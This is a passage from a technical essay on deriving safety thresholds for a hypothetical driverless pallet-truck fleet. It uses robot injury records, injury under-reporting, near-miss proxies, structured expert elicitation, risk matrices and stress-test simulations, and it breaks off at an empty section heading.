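An operator without a long record of its own might turn to public data. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses claims held by Ohio's state insurer. A search for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle) found 2,399 claims, and three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that US employers must send to the regulator OSHA after a hospital admission, an amputation or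 the loss of an eye. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is based on a search of a national census of deaths at work.

| Record | Period | Cases involving robots | Cases with mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio compensation claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 64 |
| US severe injury reports (Sanders and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 23 |
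| US deaths at work (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 7 |

None of these counts gives a rate, because there is no matching figure for the hours the robots worked. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate rates per employee, because they lacked reliable staff numbers for all employers. They found that yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Newer safety standards may have helped, as they suggest, but claims would also fall if fewer people worked near robots. Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen, though worldwide installations are a poor substitute for the hours robots worked in the United States.

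Only four of the Ohio claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities, and together they cost $3,406. These figures don't show that warehouse robots are harmless, because most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so their injuries are missing from the data, and these companies are the most likely to run big robot fleets. The sector codes also describe the employer rather than the workplace. Suresh and colleagues found 114 claims from temporary-employment agencies, which count as services, although 98 of them involved people working in manufacturing. Claims from agency workers in warehouses could be misclassified for the same reason. Across all sectors, 108 claimants were labourers or people who move freight, stock and materials.

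To set its failure threshold, the operator needs to know what share of contacts end in serious injury, but it cannot calculate this from the severe injury reports. Employers file no report when a truck bumps someone harmlessly, so every case in the data is severe.

These records are more useful for learning how robots hurt people. Mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet in the reports that Sanders and colleagues examined, while stationary robots mainly severed fingers and fractured heads and torsos. Of the 41 deaths, 24 happened during maintenance. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed them. In one of the Ohio claims, an employee reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and the wheel ran over his hand. A limit on failures to yield in the aisles would not have prevented either accident, so the pallet truck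 operator needs to treat maintenance as a separate hazard and count its incidents separately.

### Forklifts and heavy trucks as baselines

It is hard to find out how many hours manually driven forklifts run, although they seem the obvious public baseline for a driverless pallet truck. Injury statistics usually give injuries per worker or per hour worked, and few of those hours are spent driving forklifts. Suppose a country records 8,000 serious forklift injuries a year. If it has between 0.8 and 1.2 million forklifts, and each runs between 1,000 and 2,000 hours a year, the rate is between 3.3 and 10 injuries per million truck-hours. Better injury records would not narrow that range, because it comes from uncertainty about truck-hours. An operator that followed ISO 21448's worst-case rule would have to use 3.3, the lowest rate in the range.

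Using the wrong measure of exposure can also create a false trend. Occupational Health & Safety (2026) cites government figures showing that warehouse injuries in the US rose from 42,500 to more than 80,500 while the number of warehouses grew by 14%, an increase of about 66% in injuries per warehouse. But if working hours per warehouse also rose by 66%, the injury rate per hour did not change. The figures also combine collisions with back strains and falls, so they would be a poor baseline for trucks even with the right hours.

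Heavy road trucks are an easier case because traffic authorities estimate how far vehicles travel, but choosing comparable roads is difficult. Suppose that human-driven trucks have three injury crashes per million kilometres in cities and 0.5 on motorways, and that they drive half their distance on each, for an average of 1.75. A driverless truck that works only on motorways could meet that average with an injury crash rate 3.5 times that of human drivers on the same roads.

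### Injuries that nobody recorded

Every rate so far depends on people reporting injuries. *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance* (2018), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, cites a former OSHA head's estimate that employers fail to report perhaps half or more of severe injuries. The estimate rests partly on comparisons with compensation claims. In one such comparison described in the audit, Massachusetts employers had reported only 38 of 120 amputations. Of two states that made their own checks, one found less than 25% of injuries missing and the other about 50%, so no single correction factor would suit all of these states.

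Incident records sometimes omit whole workplaces. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), from the US Congress's audit office, estimated that employers filed the required annual injury summaries for only 46% of establishments in 2018. OSHA has since increased reminders and citations, and more employers now file.

Other injuries may never enter a company's log. More than two-thirds of Amazon warehouse workers surveyed had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the job (Day, 2023, *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years*). The Senate committee also alleged that Amazon often gave injured workers first aid instead of referring them to a doctor, and a referral can determine whether an injury is officially recorded. Amazon told the Associated Press that it does not systematically under-report injuries and that a six-month federal investigation had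 found no "intentional, willful, or systemic errors".

Missing injuries have opposite effects in the two records that the pallet truck operator compares. If the manual trucks' record contains only half of the serious injuries, the true number is 12, or four per million hours. With the same safety factor, the threshold would be two per million. By using the uncorrected record, the operator sets a limit twice as strict as it intended. This may delay a useful machine, but it does not expose workers to more danger than the operator thinks it has accepted.

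Unrecorded injuries make the new fleet look safer than it is. If the driverless trucks injure 1.6 people per million hours but the log contains only half of the injuries, the recorded rate is 0.8 and the fleet appears to meet its limit of 1.

If both records omit the same share of injuries, the comparison is still valid. If that share is half, a recorded rate of one per million means a true rate of two, which is half the manual trucks' true rate of four, although twice as many people are injured as the threshold states. The shares probably differ, though, because a driverless truck can log every contact automatically, while a driver who clips a colleague's heel may not report it. But managers who want the new fleet to succeed may be slow to classify an injury as serious.

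The operator can estimate how many injuries are missing from the accident log by comparing it with compensation claims. Suppose the log contains six serious injuries, the claims contain five, and four injuries appear in both. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5, which would raise the manual rate from 2 to 2.5 per million. The method assumes that an injury's presence in one record does not affect its chance of being in the other. In practice, the worst injuries tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low and the resulting threshold too strict.

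Correcting the manual rate upward loosens the limit, so the operator should require stronger evidence to correct the manual record than to correct the new fleet's. In the running example, the operator makes no correction and keeps the manual rate at 2 per million.

### Whether minor injuries can stand in for serious ones

Serious injuries are so rare that safety managers often count minor ones instead. This works only if the ratio of minor to serious injuries stays roughly constant, and at Amazon it did not. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe injuries at the company's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones. The study classes an injury as severe if the worker misses work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. The non-severe injuries include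 sprains and repetitive-strain problems that often lead to lighter duties.

Anyone using minor injuries as a proxy for severe ones would have expected severe injuries to rise by 77%. The robotic sites had almost three times as many minor injuries per severe injury as the conventional sites. Burtch and colleagues attribute part of the increase in minor injuries to a faster pace of work. The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, while workers at some robotic sites described picking targets two or three times as high as at conventional sites. Those descriptions come from online posts, so they are weaker evidence than the injury records.

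The study draws partly on records from more than 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The earlier working paper's data covered more than 140 warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The keywords of Burtch and colleagues' working paper (2023) include "difference-in-differences-in-differences". In general, this method compares how two groups change and then how that difference varies along another dimension, such as type of site or time of year. It removes many fixed differences between groups, but another change at the same time could still affect the result.

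Reveal had earlier found, using company records from the same years, that serious injuries were about 50% *more* common at Amazon's robotic warehouses. It counted injuries as serious if the worker stayed on the job but with restricted duties, among other cases. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) notes that the finding is a correlation and that Amazon disputed the label "serious".

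Both findings could be true. If 23% of the injuries at conventional sites were severe by the stricter definition, a 40% fall in those and a 77% rise in the rest would add up to a 50% increase overall:

$$0.23 \times 0.60 + 0.77 \times 1.77 \approx 1.50$$

This shows only that the findings are compatible, because the two analyses used different methods. But it also means that an operator could report either a safety gain or a safety loss from nearly the same events, depending on its cutoff for a serious injury. The operator has to set that cutoff before it looks at the new fleet's record.

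Amazon tells its critics that conditions have improved. It has objected that a union coalition's reports use old data, according to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*. Amazon's own figures show a 43% fall in the worldwide rate of recordable injuries over six years and a 70% fall in the rate of injuries that led to lost working time. These figures do not separate robotic from conventional warehouses, so they cannot confirm or refute what Burtch and colleagues found.

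They do show the same instability in the ratio. In Amazon's US warehousing operations, recordable injuries fell by 39% and lost-time injuries by 79%, so the share of recordable injuries that caused lost time fell to about a third of its earlier level. Safety improvements may have mainly prevented serious injuries, or more injured people may have moved to light duties instead of staying at home. In either case, an estimate of lost-time injuries based on the old ratio would now be almost three times the actual number.

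The study provides indirect evidence about collisions. Most of the additional injuries were strains, and many of Amazon's mobile robots work in restricted areas away from people. Strains are a poor guide to collisions because the two have different causes, such as a picking target that leads to a shoulder injury and a pallet truck that hits someone's foot.

### When near misses are usable

Near misses are a better substitute if they are an earlier stage of the same accident. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that splits the rate of an unwanted event into the rate of its trigger and the probability that the trigger leads to the event. Their example is an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. Its software must first wrongly predict a collision, and most such predictions never lead to braking. Engineers can estimate the rate of false predictions with less driving because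 they are more frequent than false braking.

For the pallet trucks, the trigger could be a close encounter, in which a moving truck comes within half a metre of a person. The derivation of the failure threshold assumed that 20% of contacts cause serious injury, so a harm threshold of one per million hours permits five contacts per million. The limit on close encounters is then

$$\text{close encounters per hour} \le \frac{\text{permitted contacts per hour}}{\text{upper bound on the share that end in contact}}$$

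Suppose the operator has examined 200 close encounters and two of them ended in contact. The observed share is 1%, but the 97.5% upper confidence bound on the true share is 3.6%. That bound limits the trucks to one close encounter per 7,200 hours, or about 55 a year across the fleet. Using the observed share would have allowed 200 a year. If the operator also uses 97.5% confidence when it tests the rate of close encounters, the combined result has at least 95% confidence, because the two error probabilities add up to at most 5%.

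The 3.6% applies to only one version of the policy, as do the probabilities behind the failure threshold. The operator has to estimate the figure again whenever the policy is updated, and separately for places where the danger differs.

Collecting near misses from sensor logs is more reliable than relying on workers' reports. If workers stop filling in forms because nobody acts on them, the number of reported near misses falls even though the trucks drive as before.

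### Records from other machines and other sites

A developer may have millions of hours of experience with an older controller and want to apply it to a new one. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method of adjusting probabilities from an earlier system to a later one. One partial remedy is to run the new software on sensor data that the old machines recorded. The developer then has to show that the old data resemble what the new machine will encounter. They may not, because a controller's behaviour affects what happens around it. If the old policy took every corner slowly, its recordings contain hardly any scenes in which a person steps out in front of a fast truck. A new policy that takes corners at 2 metres per second will meet such scenes regularly.

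Records from fixed robots differ even more. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 robot accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Of the 369 accidents, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% while the robot was operating, typically during irregular tasks such as removing an object without stopping the machine properly. In about half of the cases, the robot trapped or crushed part of the person's body. Most of these workers had gone to the robot, whereas a pallet truck drives to where people are working. Fences and rules about switching off the power address the Korean accidents, but would do little to protect an order picker who steps out of an aisle.

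Injury rates can differ widely between warehouse companies, even in the same country. In 2020, serious injuries were about twice as likely in Amazon's warehouses as in those of other companies, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*. The Center, a coalition of unions that is critical of Amazon, found a similar ratio for 2024 in its own analysis. Infobae reports that a Senate investigation put Amazon's injuries in 2023 at 30% above the industry average. The Senate figure may be lower partly because the industry average includes Amazon's own warehouses, which raise it. These figures cover injuries of every kind, but a truck operator that borrowed another company's baseline could face a similar discrepancy.

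Statistical tests will often miss such differences when the records are small. Suppose the invented operator wants to add the record of a second warehouse company, whose manual trucks injured one person in 2 million hours, a quarter of the operator's own rate. If both companies had the same true rate, there would still be a 16% chance that at least six of the seven injuries fell in the operator's 3 million hours. Combining the records would give 1.4 injuries per million hours and a narrower interval, but the test cannot show that the two workplaces are alike. The operator has to compare them directly, including how many people walk among the trucks, how fast the trucks go and what each company records as a serious injury.

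## Asking experts what they expect and what they would tolerate

The driverless pallet trucks have no operating record yet, so the hypothetical operator has to ask people who know scanners, trucks and warehouses how often the scanner and a worker's own reactions will fail to prevent contact. It also has to ask how many serious injuries from the fleet would be tolerable. Staged encounters or a few years of service can prove the estimated failure rate wrong, but no measurement can disprove the tolerable number of injuries, because it is a value judgement.

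A single question can easily mix what an expert expects with what she would tolerate. Suppose the operator asks a safety engineer what rate of failures to yield is acceptable, and she answers one per 10,000 hours. If she assumes that one failure in 100 ends in a serious injury, she is accepting one serious injury per million hours. If she assumes one in 1,000, she is accepting one per 10 million hours. Unless she states her assumption, nobody can tell whether her limit should change when tests later show how often failures end in serious injury. The operator should ask separately for the probability that a failure ends in serious injury and the tolerable rate of such injuries, then calculate the failure threshold from her answers.

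### Who should answer

Anyone with relevant knowledge can help estimate how often contact will happen. That includes order pickers, who know where people cut between the racks and which corners they take without looking.

Nobody is an expert on how many injuries are tolerable in the way that an engineer can be an expert on how often a scanner misses a person. Knowing the miss rate does not entitle the engineer to decide how many broken legs are acceptable in exchange for cheaper pallet moves. The operator's management has to make that decision, within the law, because it is responsible for the consequences. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to consider relevant legislation when they derive an acceptance criterion.

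The exposed workers should help set the threshold, because the operator has an interest in a loose one and managers who set a limit alone can later loosen it without anyone else's agreement. However, workers' representatives might trade safety for pay, and agency staff and night cleaners, who also work near the trucks, often have no representative. A reasonable arrangement is for management to propose a limit and for representatives of everyone who walks among the trucks to accept or reject it before either side sees any test results. If the manual trucks' injury rate remains an upper limit, nobody can press the workers into accepting more danger than they face now.

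### The steps of an elicitation

A structured elicitation is a procedure for collecting experts' estimates so that other people can trace and check them. It starts with choosing a panel. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) describes a collection of 107 panels with an average of 11 experts each. For the pallet trucks, the panel might include a scanner engineer, a driver trainer, safety officers from two sites and an order picker. Some members should have no connection with the company that built the policy.

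A facilitator then gives everyone the same material, such as braking distances, scanner tests and the manual trucks' full injury record, and settles the wording of the questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing a hypothetical experiment that would answer the question. The facilitator might say, "Imagine 1,000 encounters in which a truck fails to yield and the person stays on a collision course with it. In how many does the truck touch the person?" The experts should also check the wording. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, they clarified and revised several questions before answering them.

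Each expert answers with three quantiles instead of one best guess. The 5th percentile is a number that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, the 50th is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the 95th has a 5% chance of being too low. The outer two are the ends of a 90% interval. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* calls this a three-step format. In a four-step format, experts also state how confident they are that their interval contains the true value.

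The experts in the food price study gave their estimates to the facilitator in confidence. Confidentiality matters in a company, where a junior engineer may not want to contradict the head of automation. The facilitator then shows the panel all the answers without names and asks what would have to be true for the highest and lowest to be right. The discussion is meant to bring out facts and assumptions that some members missed. The experts then revise their estimates, again in private, and the facilitator combines them.

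The setting also affects the quality of the answers. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping enough reply. They find that individual interviews reveal more of an expert's reasoning, while a supervised meeting is faster but engages each person less.

### Delphi, Sheffield and the classical model

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, without needing to meet. Between rounds, the facilitator circulates a summary of their answers and reasons. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank, but experts may move towards the middle simply because they can see the group's answers.

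In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), experts make private estimates, then meet to discuss them and agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. A good facilitator can use the meeting to resolve misunderstandings that would go unnoticed if a formula combined the estimates, but a forceful speaker can dominate the discussion.

Agreement is weak evidence that a panel is right. In 40 panels asked questions with known answers, Cooke found that agreement about the intervals was associated with accuracy only when the panel was accurate overall. In inaccurate panels, the experts who agreed with the others tended to do worse.

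Cooke's own method, the classical model, tests the experts instead of asking them to agree. They answer about ten calibration questions from their field, whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon know. For the pallet trucks, the facilitator might ask how many of next week's 200 staged encounters will end with the scanner stopping the truck in time. The experts don't need to know the answers, but their intervals should contain the correct values about as often as they claim.

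Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, explain the scoring. The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, and an accurate expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in them. If *p* stands for these expected shares, *s* for the observed shares and *n* for the number of questions, the accuracy score is

$$1 - F_{\chi^2_3}\!\left(2n \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

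where $F_{\chi^2_3}$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the approximate probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions with 90% intervals. For the first, one true value falls below the interval, four fall in the lower half and five in the upper half, which gives a score of about 0.68. For the second, three fall below the interval, two in the lower half, three in the upper half and two above. Her intervals miss half the true values, and she scores about 0.014.

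The facilitator multiplies this accuracy score by a second score, which rewards narrow intervals, and scales the products so that the weights add up to one. Even if the second expert's score for narrowness is twice the first expert's, she gets only 4% of the weight. If the facilitator required an accuracy score of at least 0.05, she would get none. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains that the method deliberately gives accuracy much more influence than narrowness, so that experts cannot gain much weight by sounding precise.

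### How well experts do

People, including experts, are usually too sure of their estimates. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time. In their experiment, computing professionals and university students were about equally overconfident, although the professionals' intervals lay closer to the truth. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a similar gap in surveys of national security officials, where statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time. These surveys tested intuition rather than judgments from a structured process, but about three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' structured studies also failed a test of accuracy at the 5% level.

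Such errors are large enough to affect a threshold. Suppose an expert puts the chance of contact at 0.1, with a 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.2. If that interval has only a 50% chance of containing the true value, and her errors are normally distributed on a log scale, then a well-calibrated 90% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.54.

Researchers disagree more about whether weighting helps. In an early comparison of 45 cases, the classical model's performance weights beat equal weights in 44, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they were scored on the same questions used to set them. To avoid this problem in 49 later studies, Cooke and colleagues set the weights on about 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42. If the methods were equally good, each would win about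 half the time, so this is strong evidence that performance weights help, though it comes from the method's inventor and his co-authors.

They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels.

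The advantage of performance weighting over equal weighting is mostly in narrower intervals. On questions that were not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted combinations had a mean accuracy score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Trading accuracy for narrower intervals is less attractive for a safety limit than the overall score suggests, because an interval whose upper end is too low can lead the operator to allow too many failures.

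A single panel's weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights repeatedly, using 13 of the questions each time. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them ranged from no weight to all of it, depending on which questions were left out. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes a panel of nine in which two surgical residents earned 93% of the weight after 14 questions. Across the patients described, the estimated risk of death within 30 days ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. If performance weights lowered a warehouse panel's estimate of danger as much, the operator would loosen its limit because of two people's answers.

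*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites studies in which weighting experts equally did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. It also cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, far more than the usual ten. The calibration test can still identify very poor experts, who are common. Ten questions about one scanner may provide less evidence than ten independent ones, because one misunderstanding can spoil several answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

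The pallet truck operator would do well to collect intervals, ask test questions where it can find good ones, and calculate the threshold once with each kind of weight. If the two results differ greatly, it should find out which expert's answers cause the difference before using either.

### Averaging three experts

Suppose three experts on the invented panel put the chance that nothing prevents contact in a dangerous encounter at 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. If the other probabilities and the harm threshold stay the same, using the arithmetic mean of 0.21 limits the policy to about one failure to yield per 2,000 vehicle-hours. Using the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of 0.1 allows one failure per 1,000 vehicle-hours.

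The arithmetic mean is right if each expert is equally likely to be the one who knows the true chance. A fleet running at one failure per 1,000 hours would cause 0.2, 1 or 5 serious injuries per million hours, depending on who is right. The average is about 2.1, twice the harm threshold. The high estimate deserves its large influence because most of the expected injuries come from the possibility that it is correct.

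The geometric mean treats each estimate as the true value multiplied by a random error, and assumes an estimate is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low. This is reasonable if the experts are all estimating the same quantity, none is better informed than the others, and their errors are independent. But experts who have read the same scanner manual may all be wrong in the same direction.

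Another flaw of the geometric mean is that, for probabilities, it depends on how the question is worded. If the facilitator asks for the chance that contact *is* avoided, the same experts answer 0.98, 0.9 and 0.5. The geometric mean is then 0.76, which leaves a 0.24 chance of contact instead of 0.1. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a 0.12 chance of contact with either wording, or one failure per 1,200 hours. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities doesn't depend on the wording either.

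Averages of best guesses can be far off when the quantity has no upper limit. In an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when Cooke and colleagues combined the experts' full distributions, the combined median was close to 200. Across all the studies, errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as large as those from the best performance weighting. Adding experts does not solve this, and Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that analysts should not combine experts' point estimates at all.

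A probability cannot exceed 1, so one extreme answer distorts the result less here. The operator still needs each expert's distribution, because the expected number of injuries depends on the mean of the combined distribution, which is the average of the experts' means. If 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 are medians, the means may be higher, and in that case even one failure per 2,000 hours is too many.

Averaging the endpoints of experts' intervals is another mistake. Cooke and colleagues give an example in which two experts' 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. The averaged interval runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original, although both experts consider those values very unlikely. A proper combination preserves the disagreement by spreading the probability over both intervals.

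The three experts may not even disagree. Perhaps the first imagined an open aisle, the second a junction and the third the blind end of a rack. Each could then be right about one place, and the operator should weight the answers by how many dangerous encounters happen there. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the overall chance of contact is

$$0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.092$$

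With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the figure is 0.19. Counting where people cross the trucks' paths would resolve more uncertainty than another round of estimates.

### Turning a stated tolerance into a rate

People rarely express what they would tolerate in injuries per vehicle-hour. Suppose management and the workers' representatives agree that the fleet may cause at most one serious injury in ten years. In that time, the 100 trucks run 4 million hours, so the limit is

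$$\frac{1}{10 \times 400{,}000} = 0.25 \text{ serious injuries per million vehicle-hours}$$

This is four times as strict as the operator's limit based on its incident records. If nothing prevents contact in 10% of dangerous encounters, the policy may fail to yield once per 4,000 hours.

The conversion treats "at most one" as an average of one. Under the Poisson model, a fleet with that average has a 26% chance of causing two or more serious injuries in ten years. If the representatives want to be 95% sure of no more than one, the average has to be 0.36 in ten years, or about 0.09 per million hours. This second interpretation is almost three times as strict, so the facilitator has to ask which one they mean.

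The way a question expresses risk can also influence the answer. If 500 people work among the trucks, one injury in ten years means a risk for each person of 1 in 5,000 per year, or about 1 in 125 over a 40-year career. Someone who readily accepts one injury in ten years may hesitate at 1 in 125. A facilitator who presents only one of these figures can push the answer up or down, so the group should see all three before it decides.

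The group also has to say whether its tolerance applies to the whole fleet or to each hour a truck operates, because a fixed hourly limit would allow more injuries among the same people if the operator bought more trucks.

### Risk matrices and scores

Many safety assessments use a risk matrix instead of rates. The matrix is a grid that combines grades for severity and likelihood. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) propose a recent version in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. Assessors break a job into steps and use guide words such as "early" or "none" to imagine how each step might go wrong. They then score severity and occurrence from 1 to 10 and multiply the two scores.

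| Product | Risk level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Acceptable | None |
| 3–9 | Low | Keep the risk under control |
| 10–25 | Moderate | A check is advisable |
| 26–49 | Increased | Inspect and add measures |
| 50–79 | High | Assess and reduce the risk |
| 80–100 | Unacceptable | Stop work at once |

The demonstration is a simulated workstation where a robot and a worker assemble children's skateboards. The worst hazard was a puncture wound to a worker who reaches in before the robot has finished placing a wheel. It scored 7 for severity and 9 for occurrence, giving a product of 63. With cameras and force limits added to the plan, the product fell to 6. The paper's six authors set the scores by brainstorming together and required at least five of them to agree. Hamrikova and colleagues acknowledge that relying on expert consensus for occurrence is a key limitation. The procedure also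 omits the private estimates and intervals that would show how far the six differed.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections to such grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He argued that they give the same rating to very different risks, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and rely on severity judgements that nobody can make objectively when the outcome is uncertain. He also showed that they can do worse than choosing at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common in workplaces.

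These problems are easy to reproduce with the 2026 scale. The pallet trucks' failure threshold allows the fleet to fail to yield 400 times a year, but an assessor might well call 40 times a year "frequent" too and give both the top score of 10. Nobody could then tell from the score whether the fleet is at its limit or at a tenth of it. The scale can also rank risks in the wrong order. A deep cut that happens several times a year might score 6 × 8 = 48, while a death expected once in several decades scores 10 × 4 = 40.

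Results also depend on how finely the assessors divide the hazards. One hazard with a severity of 6 and an occurrence of 5 scores 30, so it requires new measures. If they split it into ten narrower scenarios, each with an occurrence of 2, each one scores 12 and needs only a check, although the total danger has not changed.

Hamrikova and colleagues add a rule that any hazard with a severity of 7 or more counts as at least "increased". Without it, a fracture that the assessors consider very unlikely would score 7 × 1 = 7 and pass as low. But under this rule, a truck heavy enough to break a leg can never be rated lower than "increased", however rarely it touches anyone, so the assessors would have no criterion for when to stop adding measures.

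Defenders of the matrix usually say it is for ranking hazards, not measuring them. A team can use one at the design stage, when no data exist and changes cost little, and managers can follow the result without statistical training. This defence is fair if the hazards differ greatly, but Cox's objection applies to rankings too, so teams should not base decisions on small differences in score. The list of scenarios is probably more useful than the scores. For the pallet trucks, the list could show which behaviours need their own failure thresholds, which the operator would then derive from rates.

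### Recent accidents, commercial interest and zero risk

An irrelevant number can shift an estimate. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

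The last accident can act as an anchor in the same way. The operator's manual trucks seriously injured six people on foot in five years, so under the Poisson model about 70% of years have at least one such injury. One accident is therefore unsurprising, but a panel that meets the week after it may give much higher estimates than one that meets after a quiet year. The facilitator can reduce this effect by presenting the full five-year record first and asking for the ends of the interval before the best guess.

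Bias from commercial interest is harder to correct. If the expert who said 0.02 works for the company that sells the scanner, and the operator uses only his estimate, the operator will allow the policy to fail once per 200 hours, five times as often as with an estimate of 0.1. Test questions may not expose the bias, because he can answer them honestly to earn a high weight and then skew the one answer that affects sales. The operator should let suppliers present their evidence to the panel but leave the estimates to people who gain nothing from the result.

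Workers and managers may both answer that no injury is tolerable. That is a reasonable aim, but a harm threshold of zero gives a failure threshold of zero, which no machine can meet. If the operator keeps its manual trucks for that reason, it can expect about eight serious injuries to people on foot over the same 4 million hours. The facilitator can instead ask which of two real options people prefer, or what further reduction they would want before accepting the new trucks.

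A group that insists on zero serious injuries may accept a very low rate. Betschinske and colleagues mention a principle called "Effectively No Fleet Incidents", which Stellet and others proposed for road vehicles. For the pallet trucks, this could mean requiring a 95% chance that the whole fleet goes ten years without a serious injury. The limit would then be one serious injury per 78 million vehicle-hours, or about 195 years of the fleet's work.

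## Estimating failure rates with stress-test simulations

Engineers can stage a few hundred encounters between a pallet truck and a dummy in a warehouse, or run thousands overnight in a simulator. They use simulated stress tests to find situations in which the policy fails, so that they can fix it, and to estimate how often it will fail in service. A search succeeds if it finds one failure, however rare the situation, but an estimate also requires knowing how common that situation is.

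Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk that a technology poses. Scenario tests measure microscopic risk, but the operator's limit of one failure to yield per 1,000 vehicle-hours applies to macroscopic risk.

### From hard crossings to vehicle-hours

The operator of the hypothetical fleet simulates 1,000 hard crossings, in which a person steps out from behind a rack or a stack of pallets just ahead of the truck. The policy fails to yield in 40 of them, or 4%. That figure depends on which crossings the engineers chose to simulate, so it is not the fleet's failure rate. If they had added 9,000 easy crossings and the policy had yielded in all of them, the figure would have been 0.4%.

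To get a rate, the operator multiplies the 4% by how often hard crossings happen in real work:

failures per hour = hard crossings per hour × share of hard crossings in which the policy fails

If a truck meets one hard crossing in 200 hours, the policy fails once in 5,000 hours, well within the limit. If it meets one in 20 hours, the policy fails once in 500 hours, twice the permitted rate. The simulated results are the same in both cases, so the operator can't find out which rate is right by simulating more hard crossings and has to count them in the warehouse.

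The frequency of hard crossings is often less certain than the controller's failure rate in simulations of them. If 40 of 1,000 simulated runs fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 2.9% to 5.4%. If the operator found 20 hard crossings in 4,000 hours of recordings from its manual trucks, the 95% interval for their frequency is about one in 130 hours to one in 330. Watching more recordings would narrow the estimate of the overall failure rate more than running more simulations.

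The mix of crossings within the stress set also affects the estimated failure rate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 crossings take place in dim light and account for 35 of the 40 failures. If half of the hard crossings in the real warehouse are dim, the policy fails in about 18% of hard crossings, or once every 1,100 hours.

Ordinary crossings also contribute to the failure rate. Four people an hour cross each truck's path, so even a tiny failure probability per crossing adds up. If the policy passes 10,000 simulated ordinary crossings without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 3 failures in 10,000 crossings, or one in about 830 hours, which is too high to show that the policy meets its limit. With 100,000 crossings and no failures, the bound is one in about 8,300 hours. The operator's estimate of one failure in 5,000 hours assumes that ordinary crossings add almost nothing.

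### Sampling from a scenario distribution

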